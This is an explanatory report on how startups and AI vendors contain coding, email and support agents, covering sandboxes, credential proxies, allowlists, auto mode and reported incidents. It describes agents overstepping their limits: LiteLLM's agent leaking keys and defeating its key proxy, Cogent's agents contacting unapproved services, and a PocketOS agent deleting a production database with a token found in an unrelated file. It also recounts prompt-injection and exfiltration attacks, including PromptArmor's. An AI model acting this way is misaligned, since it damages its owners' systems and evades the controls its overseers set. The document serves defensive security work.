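LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting applications to different AI models, built a coding agent that takes tickets from the company's task list, proposes fixes and answers questions in Slack. In *How we built a background agent to cover 30% of our backlog*, its chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaffer, report that the agent could read real keys and kept copying them from its environment variables into code commits and Slack messages. Three weeks into the project, they estimated that the agent covered about 30 per cent of the engineering tickets that used to need a person each week.

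They responded by giving the agent stand-in keys. A proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the internet, replaced each stand-in with the real key as a request went out. The agent got around this too, because the proxy would insert a real key into a request to any destination. The agent used this flaw to recover the real keys and saved them to its memory. Dholakia and Jaffer mention no outside attacker. In the corrected version, each key works with only one destination, so the proxy inserts the GitHub token only into requests to GitHub.

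This is among the most useful accounts any company has published, because it describes a plausible safeguard and how it failed. Even after the fix, an agent with a broad GitHub token can still misuse it on GitHub, for example by publishing private code there. So the invoicing company's founders would need both this kind of proxy and a narrower token for the bug-sorting agent.

LiteLLM also changed where its agent runs, in the opposite direction from Browser Use. It first ran the whole agent in a sandbox, but booting a new sandbox to answer a quick question in Slack was slow and wasteful. It then moved the reasoning loop to a shared server with no command line and kept the sandbox for running code. Both companies were mainly trying to improve speed and reliability. For preventing key theft, the layout matters less than whether code the agent runs can read a real key.

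In *How I Sandbox AI Coding Agents*, the independent developer zachoverzero describes a similar arrangement that he built for himself. He gives each client a separate virtual machine and each task a temporary sandbox inside it. The sandbox contains stand-in keys, and a gateway outside it replaces them with the real ones. Claude Code checked the stand-in key before sending any request and rejected it, so he had to supply it through a different setting.

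He also installed a guard that blocks dangerous shell commands. When he tested it by running a malicious command through the agent, the guard didn't block it. It checked only the commands that his own software started, not the ones Claude Code ran itself. He then attached the guard directly to Claude Code, through a settings file that the agent cannot change. He says a determined agent would probably still find a way out.

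### Cogent's network rule

Cogent sells agents that help large companies decide which security flaws to fix. The agents query customers' security data, write plans for fixing flaws and create tickets for engineers. Cogent has raised a $42 million Series A, so it has far more money than most companies at the stage discussed here. In January 2026, its chief technology officer explained in *What We Learned Building Safe Agents for Enterprise Security* (Sng, 2026) why the company stopped relying on written instructions to control where its agents sent data.

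Cogent had told its agents to query only approved addresses and not to send data to external services, but they still tried to call unapproved logging services. They also tried to fetch data from web addresses in their tools' output, and followed redirects to domains outside Cogent's control. Sng doesn't say how many times this happened or whether any customer data leaked. It can happen without an attacker, since an agent trying to finish a task may follow a link simply because it looks useful.

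Cogent now blocks outbound connections from the sandbox, except those to a short list of domains. To add a domain, staff review its security, update the list and deploy a new sandbox configuration. Sng considers the inconvenience useful because it makes people think about each outside service before relying on it. The system logs blocked attempts, so staff can see what an agent tried to reach.

Sng says that no prompt injection can override this network policy. That is true of the blocked domains, but Cogent's agents can still reach the domains on the allowlist, and they also have connectors for Slack and other services.

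zachoverzero takes a looser approach to web traffic. He gives his gateway a written policy, and an AI model judges whether each outgoing request fits it. The model has blocked legitimate addresses on his own network because it didn't recognise their names. It could presumably make the opposite mistake as well, which makes it closer to the filters that Willison criticises than to Cogent's fixed list. zachoverzero backs it up with ordinary firewall rules that stop the sandbox from reaching other machines on his private network. Amy's *How we sandbox untrusted browser tools* describes something nearer to Cogent's rule: each browser run gets a temporary machine, without the usual secrets, and its own list of permitted destinations.

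Unlike Browser Use, Cogent puts real credentials inside the sandbox. It supplies temporary Amazon keys as environment variables and keeps them out of the text the model reads because, Sng says, anything in a prompt can end up in logs. The keys expire after an hour, and the system replaces them every 30 minutes. Environment variables alone don't seem to prevent leaks, since LiteLLM's agent read keys from them and posted the keys in Slack. Cogent's short expiry and blocked network limit what a thief could do with a leaked key, but a proxy that never gives the agent the key is safer if the company can manage one.

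Cogent also keeps each customer's records in a separate database. In a shared database, a query that omits the customer's name can return everyone's data. Separate databases cost more, and engineers have to repeat every structural change for each customer. Sng says it is now impossible for an agent to leak one customer's data to another. But he also says Cogent's staff can use agents to query any customer's data, with a record of each query, so the separation depends partly on who is using the agent.

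A few actions at Cogent, such as deleting customer data or changing production firewall rules, need a person's approval in Slack. Sng admits that the company hasn't worked out who should approve them or how to keep people from tiring of the requests.

The security consultancy Trail of Bits is larger and older than an early-stage startup, with about 140 people and more than a decade of security work. In *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)*, Guido describes a handbook that lists approved tools and explains the risk behind each decision. Staff run agents in sandboxes by default, and the firm manages their laptop settings centrally. For sensitive clients, agents get no web access, though the client's own code may still contain text from strangers. Guido calls the ban a blunt instrument, but a company of six could adopt it without building anything.

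### Production databases and code changes

Wove, which makes software for global trade, gives agents read-only access to production. A complete ban would prevent many accidents, but it would also stop agents from investigating customers' problems. Wove's *How we let Claude debug our production FMS in minutes*, which appeared the month after a coding agent deleted the production database at PocketOS, rejects both a ban and a direct database login.

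Wove's Claude Code agent requests data by filling in a structured form with the table, columns and conditions, and cannot write its own database commands. Wove's software checks the table and column names against the real database, builds the query and runs it in a read-only transaction, which prevents a faulty or malicious request from changing records. The agent can get at most 1,000 rows per query, its access tokens expire after 15 minutes, and the software logs every request.

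In one case, a customer asked why a customs entry was failing its checks. The agent fetched the failed check and the attached documents, and found that the invoice and the packing list had different product codes. Wove says this took 90 seconds, and that an engineer would have needed two to three hours, including the wait. When a problem requires a change, the agent proposes new code or writes a script for a person to review.

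Wove says its agent structurally cannot delete anything. That is true for this route into the database, provided the company's software opens every transaction as read-only. Using a database account without write permission would add protection in case a programmer forgot that setting. The agent could still bypass these controls if it had access to a laptop that stored an administrator's database password.

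The design does less to prevent data theft. Wove acknowledges that the agent's credential gives it broad read access across customers, and considers this acceptable for a small, trusted engineering team. But the agent also reads documents that customers supply, so a PDF invoice with hidden instructions could reach an agent that can look up other customers' records. Wove describes no restriction on where the agent can then send those records. Its rule guards well against accidents like the PocketOS one, but still allows the combination of untrusted documents, private data and a way to send data out, which separation rules are meant to prevent.

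Ardent, a startup that launched through the investor Y Combinator, first built a coding agent that wrote data pipelines and changes to database structure. Ardent says that letting the agent write to production was "out of the question", but the shared test databases were out of date and agents interfered with one another's work. It concluded that each agent needed its own temporary copy of the database. It now sells these copies, and says it can clone a 1.6-terabyte database in six seconds. An agent can wreck a copy without doing lasting damage, but a full copy of production contains the same names and bank details as the original. A company therefore still has to keep text written by strangers away from the agent or remove the private fields first.

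The usual rule for code is that an agent proposes a change and a person merges it into the main version. Kilo's *How I Claw* describes one developer's use of OpenClaw, a personal agent that he first installed on a computer with access to all his accounts. He later moved it to an isolated server and gave it its own GitHub and GitLab accounts, with access to particular projects. The agent proposes a change under its own name, automated tests run, and he reviews the result before merging. He compares this to how a company treats an intern.

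A separate account keeps the agent out of its owner's private projects and shows who made each change, but it doesn't guarantee human review. In the post, the agent has GitLab's maintainer role, which by default can merge changes into protected branches. The post sensibly recommends a setting that requires review of the agent's changes. Without it, review would depend on the agent waiting for approval before merging.

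Anthropic says that none of the startups it interviewed for its Claude Code guide lets agents merge code into the main version unchecked. The guide covers code quality much more than access controls. Zingage's chief executive, for example, recalls giving Claude full autonomy early on and getting plausible code that drifted from the product's design. His team then wrote 567 lines of rules about how it works.

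### Agents that write but cannot send

There are few accounts of writing agents, and most come from companies that sell such agents. The most common rule is that the agent may draft a message but a person must send it.

The founder of FlatNine, a small software business, has an agent called Carla that checks his inbox every hour. It sorts the 20 most recent emails and drafts replies to those that need one. If a reply requires a price, a promise or another fact the agent doesn't have, it flags the email for him instead. It reads his earlier messages to the same person to match his tone. It never sends, archives or deletes an email. He says this keeps him accountable for what goes out under his name.

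Carla also works on FlatNine's sales records. It reads each customer's emails and notes, and can move a deal from one stage to the next. The founder ran this part in read-only mode, with the agent suggesting changes, until he trusted its judgement. Only he can mark a deal as won or lost. Carla has all three properties in the Rule of Two because it reads strangers' messages, has access to private records and can change some of them. The draft rule prevents a hidden instruction from sending data by email, but a prospect's message could still distort the sales records, though the harm would probably be small and easy to reverse.

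Town, which raised a $55 million Series A in June 2026, sells an email assistant with a similar default. In WorkOS's *Jean-Denis Greze on why Town's agent can't send email* (2026), the company's co-founder says the main reason is embarrassment. Users can edit or delete a bad draft, but they may abandon the product if it sends a foolish email. Greze also mentions that a bad draft doesn't leak data. He accepts that the default makes the assistant less powerful.

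Town lets users relax the rule for particular tasks. After a user approves about ten actions of the same kind, such as forwarding certain emails to a billing department, the assistant offers to stop asking for approval. If the user has edited or declined to send half of them, it never makes the offer. Only the user can grant this permission, because Greze doesn't want the AI to change its own permissions.

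Ten good drafts are reasonable evidence that the assistant understands a routine task, but little evidence of how it will handle an eleventh email that contains an attack, because the first ten emails were probably harmless. An automation is safer when its destination is fixed. If it can forward invoices only to the company's billing address, a stranger can't redirect them.

A rule that an agent may only draft emails also needs technical enforcement. Google's permission for creating Gmail drafts also allows sending, so a founder who wants a draft-only agent has to withhold the sending tool or put a program between the agent and Gmail that blocks sending. *Agentic Email*, on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, gives a second-hand account of one person's stricter setup. The agent has read-only access to email and no internet connection, and it prepares draft replies and other actions. This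 closes outbound channels that a draft-only rule might leave open.

### Splitting the reader from the actor

Pylon, which sells customer-support software, uses several agents with different access because a support agent that answers customers immediately can't wait for a person to send each reply. In *The agent that talks can't look. The agent that looks can't talk*, Zhao (2026) explicitly bases this division on the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two.

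Pylon's Support Agent replies to customers without human review. It cannot read past tickets or internal notes, and its connectors to other systems are off by default. The Background Agent can read the ticket history and use connectors, but a person must approve its replies before they reach a customer. Two other agents work inside an employee's session with that employee's permissions, and their replies also need approval.

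When the Background Agent investigates a problem, Pylon does not let it give the Support Agent a summary to send, because the two agents together would then complete the trifecta. Zhao adds that redacting the summary would not neutralise an injected instruction and would only keep it out of the records that staff check later.

Pylon also controls which customer's data its tools can fetch. The software takes the account and email address from its own records, and the agent cannot see or change them. The invoicing company checks invoice numbers against the sender's account for the same purpose.

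The division has drawbacks. Because the Support Agent can't consult old tickets, Pylon builds it a knowledge base from 90 days of resolved ones, after removing personal and account details. If that step misses a detail, the agent could repeat it to a stranger. The tickets also contain customers' own words, so an instruction written by a customer might end up in the knowledge base. And although a person approves the Background Agent's replies, a connector that can post elsewhere would give it another way to send information out. Pylon's customers would need to check what each connector can do before relying on the split.

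C1, which sells software for managing employees' access to company systems, separates its agents in another way. Querna's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* builds on a design of Willison's in which one model reads untrusted text and another takes actions. At C1, quarantined agents read the reasons people give when they request access, but have no tools for approving anything. Privileged agents can approve or deny requests, but never see the original text. Each privileged agent has a fixed set of tools and its own identity in the system, so administrators can review or revoke its access as they would an employee's.

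A quarantined agent usually passes on a choice from a fixed list. If someone writes that a request is critical and needs immediate approval, the quarantined agent might report to the privileged agent only that the sender considers it urgent. A choice among eight categories carries three bits of information, too little to contain a new instruction. The sender can still influence which category the quarantined agent picks, so no category should lead to approval by itself.

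C1 sometimes passes on a cleaned summary instead, which conflicts with Pylon's practice. Pylon's caution seems right here, at least when the receiving agent can do serious harm, because a hidden instruction can survive in a summary. C1's approach is much easier to defend when it passes on fixed choices.

### The reported rules

The table matches each rule to the danger it mainly addresses.

| Rule | Main danger it addresses | Who reports it |
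|---|---|---|
| Keep real keys outside the agent's sandbox | Exposed credentials | Cundric at Browser Use; Dholakia and Jaffer at LiteLLM; zachoverzero |
| Use access tokens that expire quickly | Exposed credentials | Sng at Cogent; Wove |
| Block all network destinations except a short list | An outsider steering the agent to steal data | Sng at Cogent; Amy |
| Give agents no web access during sensitive work | An outsider steering the agent | Guido at Trail of Bits |
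| Give agents one customer's or client's data at a time | An outsider or a mistake exposing other customers' data | Sng at Cogent; zachoverzero |
| Make production access read-only | Destructive mistakes | Wove |
| Give each agent a temporary database copy | Destructive mistakes | Ardent |
| Give the agent its own account | Misuse of a person's wider access | Kilo; Querna at C1 |
| Have a person review or merge code changes | Destructive mistakes and malicious code | Kilo; Wove; startups interviewed by Anthropic |
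| Let the agent draft messages but not send them | An outsider steering the agent; embarrassing mistakes | FlatNine; Town's co-founder, interviewed by WorkOS |
| Keep past tickets from the agent that replies unsupervised | An outsider steering the agent to steal data | Zhao at Pylon |
| Keep outsiders' original text from the agent that acts | An outsider steering the agent | Querna at C1 |

### How much the accounts can establish

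These companies chose to write about their security, and startups with weak controls, such as giving every agent an administrator's password, have little reason to publicize them. The table therefore shows that the rules are workable for some firms, but not how common they are. Cogent and Town have also each raised tens of millions of dollars, much more than a typical early-stage company, and Trail of Bits is older and larger than one.

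Many of these accounts come from companies with something to sell. Browser Use, Cogent, Pylon, Town and C1 sell agents, Ardent sells the database copies it recommends, and the post on Kilo's blog ends by advertising a hosted version of OpenClaw. Zhao says that questions about prompt injection come up in nearly every security review Pylon goes through, so his post also addresses a concern of prospective customers. The admissions of failure deserve more weight, because LiteLLM gained little by revealing that its agent had defeated its key store, and Cogent's account of its failed instructions doesn't flatter its early product. Even so, both companies described these failures while promoting a solution.

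None of the accounts includes an independent check that the company follows its own rules. Wove reports that its agent has worked for months without deleting anything, but doesn't say how many sessions that covers. Even after 1,000 independent sessions without a deletion, the true rate could be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. Wove's better argument is that the database rejects writes, which an outside engineer could test in an afternoon.

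Several of the most detailed designs also concern agents that the company runs for its customers. Browser Use explains how it contains its web agents, and Pylon explains what its support agents can read. Neither account covers the coding agents on its engineers' laptops, which may have much broader access. LiteLLM, Wove, FlatNine and Trail of Bits describe agents they use for their own work, and their accounts are the closest evidence of how a young company might govern its staff's agents.

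## Protections that come with the tools

Browser Use, Cogent and LiteLLM had engineers who could build sandboxes and key stores. A six-person firm mostly relies on the default protections in its agent products, plus the few settings a founder has time to change. Some of these protections are deterministic, meaning a fixed rule permits or blocks an action. Others depend on a second model's judgement, which will sometimes be wrong.

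Written instructions give neither kind of protection, because they don't change what Claude Code permits, as Anthropic explains.

On a laptop with Anthropic's Team plan, a new Claude Code session in late 2026 normally starts like this:

| Protection | What makes the decision | In a new session |
|---|---|---|
| File and network limits on shell commands | A fixed rule in the operating system | Off |
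| Container or virtual machine around the whole agent | A fixed rule | None, unless the session runs in Anthropic's cloud |
| Allowlist of outbound destinations | A fixed rule, though a person or a model may approve new destinations | Off on a laptop; on in the cloud |
| Proxy that adds credentials | A fixed rule | None on a laptop; covers the GitHub token in the cloud |
| Lists of permitted and forbidden actions | A fixed rule | A few built-in rules; the company writes the rest |
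| Approval prompts | A person | Rare |
| Auto mode | A model | On |

A small company that changes nothing therefore depends mainly on a model's judgement. It has to switch on most of the fixed limits itself.

### Limits set by the operating system

Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox that the operating system enforces, using Apple's Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a command can change files only in the project folder and a few other permitted places, and it can connect only to approved domains, through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. Every program the command starts inherits both limits. A malicious test script therefore can't alter the laptop's startup files or contact an unapproved server, even if the model classified it as harmless.

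Agents need both network and file limits. A hijacked agent without network limits could send out any file it can read, and one without file limits could tamper with the system to gain network access.

By default, sandboxed commands can still read most files on the computer, including those in folders where developers keep keys. A founder can block access to those folders with one setting, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which also applies to the agent's file tools. Keys inside the project folder remain readable, so production keys should be stored elsewhere.

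Claude Code's sandbox is off until a user turns it on. It doesn't cover the agent's file and web tools, or connectors that run on the laptop. On Windows it works only inside WSL2, a Linux environment that the developer has to install. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, unless the `failIfUnavailable` setting is on, which makes it exit if the sandbox can't start. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can request a retry outside it, unless `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is set to false.

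The sandbox also saves time, so a founder in a hurry might want it even apart from its security benefits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that it reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent, because Claude Code can run commands inside it without asking. But some common tools, including the container program Docker, don't work inside the sandbox, so a developer has to exempt them or do without.

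### Containers and virtual machines

A container or virtual machine can enclose the whole agent, including the file tools and connectors that the command sandbox leaves out. A container has its own view of files, running programs and the network. A company can run one with no network connection, a read-only copy of the code and an account without administrator rights. A malicious program could still escape through a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which the container shares with the host computer.

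Two stronger options, gVisor and virtual machines, reduce that danger. gVisor is software that intercepts a container's requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* says gVisor adds almost no delay to pure calculation, but can make programs that constantly open and close files 10 to 200 times slower. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host. Firecracker, a slimmed-down kind of virtual machine, starts in under 125 milliseconds, which is fast enough to give every agent its own.

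Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the setup effort as medium for its ready-made development container and high for a virtual machine. The easiest choice for a small firm is probably a cloud session, which runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. By default, the session can only make outbound connections to an allowlist, and a proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the machine. The company needs only a Claude subscription and a connected GitHub account.

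The invoicing company could use a cloud session for every bug that a stranger reports, so that the stranger's text never reaches a laptop that can deploy to production. The agent could still read the private code in the session, and Anthropic warns that any sandbox with outbound access can leak what the agent can read. Isolated or not, the agent also sends the model provider the user's prompts and the files it reads.

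### Why a permitted destination can still leak

An outbound allowlist usually checks where a request is going, but not what it does there or whose account receives the data. PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork used this gap to send files out through Anthropic's own service, which the list had to allow for the product to work.

Anthropic concluded that it should treat each allowlist entry as granting access to every function at that destination. It fixed Cowork by adding another proxy, which inspects requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those that carry the session's own token. Anthropic could do this because it issues the tokens. A startup has no equally simple way to ensure that everything its agent sends to GitHub goes to the company's own account.

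Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it allows or blocks each request based only on the destination's domain name. Anthropic acknowledges that this check can be bypassed, and warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak out. A company that needs more certainty can run a proxy that decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again. The company then has to install and maintain its own security certificates in every agent's environment, which is a lot of work for six people.

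### Keeping keys out of the agent's reach

Encryption also complicates credential proxies like LiteLLM's, which add the real key after a request leaves the sandbox. When the agent opens an encrypted connection to an outside service, an ordinary proxy can't decrypt the request to insert the key.

Anthropic describes two solutions: the decrypting proxy, which works with any web service, and a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the whole authenticated request for the agent. For example, the agent can ask the tool to upload code to GitHub, and the tool logs in with a token the agent never receives. The tool avoids the certificates that the proxy requires, but someone has to write or install one for each service.

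Claude Code's sandbox settings offer a cruder protection that takes minutes to set up. They can make chosen key files unreadable and remove chosen environment variables before a command runs. A command that needs one of those keys will then fail, which is acceptable for production keys that a coding session shouldn't be using.

### Permission lists and approval prompts

Claude Code checks each action against three lists of rules, which allow it, forbid it or require a person's approval. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, rules that forbid an action apply in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks. These rules are deterministic, but a rule about a shell command matches text, so it may miss the same action written another way. Such a rule is a good precaution against accidents, but an access token without permission to delete anything is much safer against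 an attacker than a rule that forbids the delete command.

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Sessions on an Enterprise plan or an API key still start in this mode. Claude Code asks reliably, but the prompts protect users only if they read them, and by Anthropic's count users approve more than nine in ten. OpenAI's GPT-5-era guidance, *Safety in building agents*, tells developers to require approval for every connector operation, including reads. A founder who followed that advice all day would probably stop reading the prompts. It makes more sense to require approval only for a few serious actions, such as a change to production.

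Claude Code has a mode for unattended agents called `dontAsk`, which refuses any action that would otherwise need approval. If the invoicing company ran its bug-sorting agent this way, with permission only to read reports and add labels, no model would have to judge whether an action was safe. This works because the job is narrow, whereas a coding agent runs too many different commands for anyone to list them all beforehand.

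### Auto mode

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Claude Code first applies the company's own rules. It then permits most reading, as well as edits in the project folder, except for a few protected files. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which permits or blocks it. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude tries another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

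The classifier receives the user's messages, the company's standing instructions and most of the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the text the agent reads from files or web pages, so instructions a stranger has hidden there can't reach it directly, but it also has little information about what prompted an action. A separate program scans incoming text and warns the main model if something looks like an attack.

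Auto mode also covers subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task. The classifier reviews the task before a subagent begins, each action as it works, and the full record when it finishes.

By default, the classifier blocks production deployments and database migrations, mass deletion in cloud storage, and sending sensitive data to outside services. It also blocks an agent from merging a code change that no person has approved. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the assignment because it didn't match the request.

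These defaults would help protect the invoicing company from destructive mistakes, because they would make it hard for the coding agent to run a migration against production on its own initiative. But auto mode normally lets the agent push (upload) code straight to the repository's main branch. At a small company, a push to main often starts a deployment automatically, so untested code could reach customers without the agent running a deployment command. The founders should set GitHub to require a person's review before anything enters that branch. They can also add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before every push.

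By default, early versions of auto mode blocked direct pushes to the main branch, later versions allowed routine pushes, and the current version allows pushes to almost any branch of the repository. A company that relies on defaults can lose a protection in a software update without choosing to give it up.

The company also has to list its own systems in the classifier's settings. Anthropic says that by default the classifier treats only the project folder and its configured remote repositories as trusted. It will block an upload to the company's own storage until someone adds that storage to the list. The list needs some care, because the agent may send data to anything on it.

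A user can set limits in conversation too. If an engineer types "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the engineer lifts the restriction. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so the restriction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that forbids the action. A founder who wants to stop the agent from changing the billing tables should also give it a database account without write access to them.

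Auto mode began as a research preview for Team users. Anthropic warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the mode might allow some risky actions, for example when the user's intent was ambiguous, and block some harmless ones. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had chosen another default could keep it. In an October update, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps on the same plans.

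In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) writes that Anthropic staff told him nearly everyone at the company uses auto mode. It also did better than human approval in the company's tests. But Anthropic says auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. It describes the classifier as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary, and suggests adding a sandbox or container for unattended work. A startup should follow that advice, particularly since the sandbox is easy to turn on.

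### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Unlike auto mode, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode removes features by fixed rule, without using a model to judge whether a particular request looks safe. OpenAI first offered it to large organisations in February 2026, as an optional setting. By June it was also available on the Business plan, which small companies can buy online, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026).

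When Lockdown Mode is on, ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request to a site an attacker controls. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* says the setting also turns off agent mode, the research agent and file downloads, and limits the display of images. Users can still upload files and share conversations.

Hidden instructions can distort an answer even in Lockdown Mode. If an employee at the invoicing company uploads a supplier's contract that contains hidden instructions, ChatGPT might give a false summary of the payment terms. Lockdown Mode makes it harder for the supplier to get the company's data this way, but the employee still has to check the summary.

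In *OpenAI Help*, Willison (2026) welcomed the mode because its limits don't depend on AI systems that an attacker could also fool. He added that its existence implies that ChatGPT's normal settings don't give robust protection against a determined attempt to steal data.

Founders could easily overestimate what the mode covers. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a company that turns it on in ChatGPT still has to configure Codex separately. In centrally managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable connected apps, and an administrator has to choose which to allow. OpenAI advises these administrators to let an app write only when they are confident that outsiders can't see the result. Posting to a private company channel might qualify, but commenting on a public bug page would not.

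### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft contain their agents

In 2026, all three companies published accounts of how they contain agents. OpenAI (2026) described how its staff use Codex in a sandbox that limits where it can write and whether it can reach the network. When Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent reviews the request and can approve it if the risk is low or the user has clearly authorised it. The network policy allows known destinations, blocks some by name and requires approval for the rest. Web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages.

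OpenAI also keeps Codex's login credentials in the operating system's protected key store and requires staff to sign in through the company's workspace. Command rules let Codex view code changes and inspect running systems without approval. Staff can't override the administrator's requirements. The published settings are a few lines long, and a founder could adapt most of them in an afternoon.

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each product. On its chat website, Claude runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses the command sandbox, because developers can usually judge a shell command when the program asks them to approve one. Cowork is for office workers, who mostly can't, so it runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user has chosen. A user can let Cowork read and edit files in a folder but not delete them.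 For the same reason, approval prompts are a poor safeguard in a startup if a non-technical founder uses a coding agent.

Anthropic reports that in Cowork, the established isolation software held up but the allowlist proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed. Earlier, Claude Code had processed settings from an untrusted project before asking the user whether to trust it. In an internal exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that made Claude send cloud credentials to an outside address. The model-based defences did not flag the request because it came from the user. Anthropic says only limits on file access and outbound traffic would have stopped the attack.

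Microsoft redesigned its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in customers' cloud systems, after several failures that involved no attacker. In one, the agent sent a test image to a free public website because it had no tool for reading the image's text. In another, it was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one.

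Microsoft's redesigned agent runs its code in a small virtual machine with outbound traffic blocked by default. Tools inside the machine receive a single-use placeholder for each credential. When a tool makes a request, a proxy outside the machine checks that the placeholder belongs to that tool call, destination and operation, then replaces it with a short-lived real credential. This check is stricter than the one in LiteLLM's corrected proxy, which ties a key to a destination but not to a particular operation.

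Microsoft is also the most cautious about changes. Its agent can read on its own, but a person must approve every write, and the system blocks deletions. Microsoft finds this too blunt and is building a guard that will require approval depending on the operation, the target and the quality of the evidence. The agent's tools, memory and credentials depend on who is asking, so a junior employee can't use the agent for something only an administrator may do.

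*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), supports checks like Microsoft's. It recommends checking permission at every tool call, because a valid credential shows that an agent can use a system, but not that the user authorised the particular action. However, it counts enforcement while the agent runs among the main unsolved problems. Microsoft recently encountered this problem when it found that its agent could still perform a blocked action through a tool the check didn't cover. Isolation also failed in July 2026, when agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, as the research organisation METR reported that August.

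### What six people can copy

All three designs put fixed limits outside the agent and use human or automated judgement for actions that cross them. A small firm can do the same with settings already included in the tools it uses. The companies don't say how long their designs took to build, so the division below is an estimate.

| Aim | Possible in about a day | Needs staff to build and maintain |
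|---|---|---|
| Contain the agent's code | Require the sandbox on every laptop, with no fallback; use cloud sessions for strangers' bug reports | A company-run virtual machine for each agent |
| Limit where data can go | A short allowlist; stored copies of web pages for searches | A proxy that decrypts and inspects requests |
| Protect keys | The operating system's key store; staging-only tokens; hiding key files from commands | Single-use stand-ins for credentials |
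| Prevent harmful changes | Read-only database accounts; rules against deletion; human review before code enters the main branch | A guard that weighs the target and evidence for each action |
| Stop one user from borrowing another's access | Separate accounts for separate agents | Tools and memory that change with the person asking |

The founders can use the Team plan's central controls to send Claude Code's sandbox settings to every laptop. If they also use those controls to stop Claude Code from retrying commands outside the sandbox, it ignores any settings in a project's own files that would loosen the sandbox. They should then ask the agent to write a harmless test file outside the permitted folders and confirm that the write fails, since a missing component can leave the sandbox off.

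The entries in the right-hand column take time to set up, and they also need engineers who can notice and repair faults. Anthropic's and LiteLLM's failures both involved security software the companies had written themselves, and both had engineers to find and fix the problem. A firm of six that writes its own credential proxy may not notice when the proxy stops working. Such a firm would usually do better with the vendor's version, or with a token so limited that losing it does little harm.

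The invoicing company's writing agent gets the least help from these protections. A sandbox on a laptop has no effect on an agent that answers the support inbox from a server, and Lockdown Mode would take away functions the agent needs. The agent's protection has to come from the database account and the sending tool the founders give it.

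## Incidents at young companies

The invoicing company is hypothetical, but a few real companies have had similar failures and published enough detail to show which rule was missing. In the best-known case, which involved no attacker, a coding agent deleted a company's production database.

### PocketOS: a key in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. According to PocketOS founder Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway. It looked for a key that would let it do this and found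 an access token in a file unrelated to the task. With one request, it deleted the production volume and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. Crane says this took nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and Crane's customers, the rental businesses, had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the businesses rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up within the past three months had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment service was still billing them.

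Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he didn't know it could delete a volume. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that it was an account-wide token, the broadest kind Railway issues. He also concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says nobody could limit a Railway token by environment, resource or operation. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens for a single project and environment, and that "the right scope existed". Crane seems to be wrong about environments but right about operations. When a customer asked on Railway's forum in August 2026 for a read-only token to give an agent, the accepted answer was that Railway had none (dimau, in *Recommended way to work with Railway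 through AI Agents*). If Crane's domains pointed to the live service, even the narrowest token for managing them would have covered production and might still have been able to delete the volume.

Crane says PocketOS's project settings included explicit safety rules, in addition to Cursor's own instructions to the model, but these didn't prevent the incident. A separation rule would not have helped either, because no outsider's text was involved. PocketOS needed a fixed limit that kept production credentials away from an agent working on staging. It could have stored the domain token somewhere the agent couldn't read, or run the agent in a sandbox that hid unrelated files. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor asked for approval before running commands, so we can learn little about approval prompts from this case.

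### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the principles it had violated. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, although Crane presents it as the agent's own testimony. The model could not look up the computation that had produced the command. It was continuing a text that by then included the deletion and a question about who was to blame.

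The session's record can be used to check some of the reply, such as whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had read Railway's documentation first, but not the claim about guessing.

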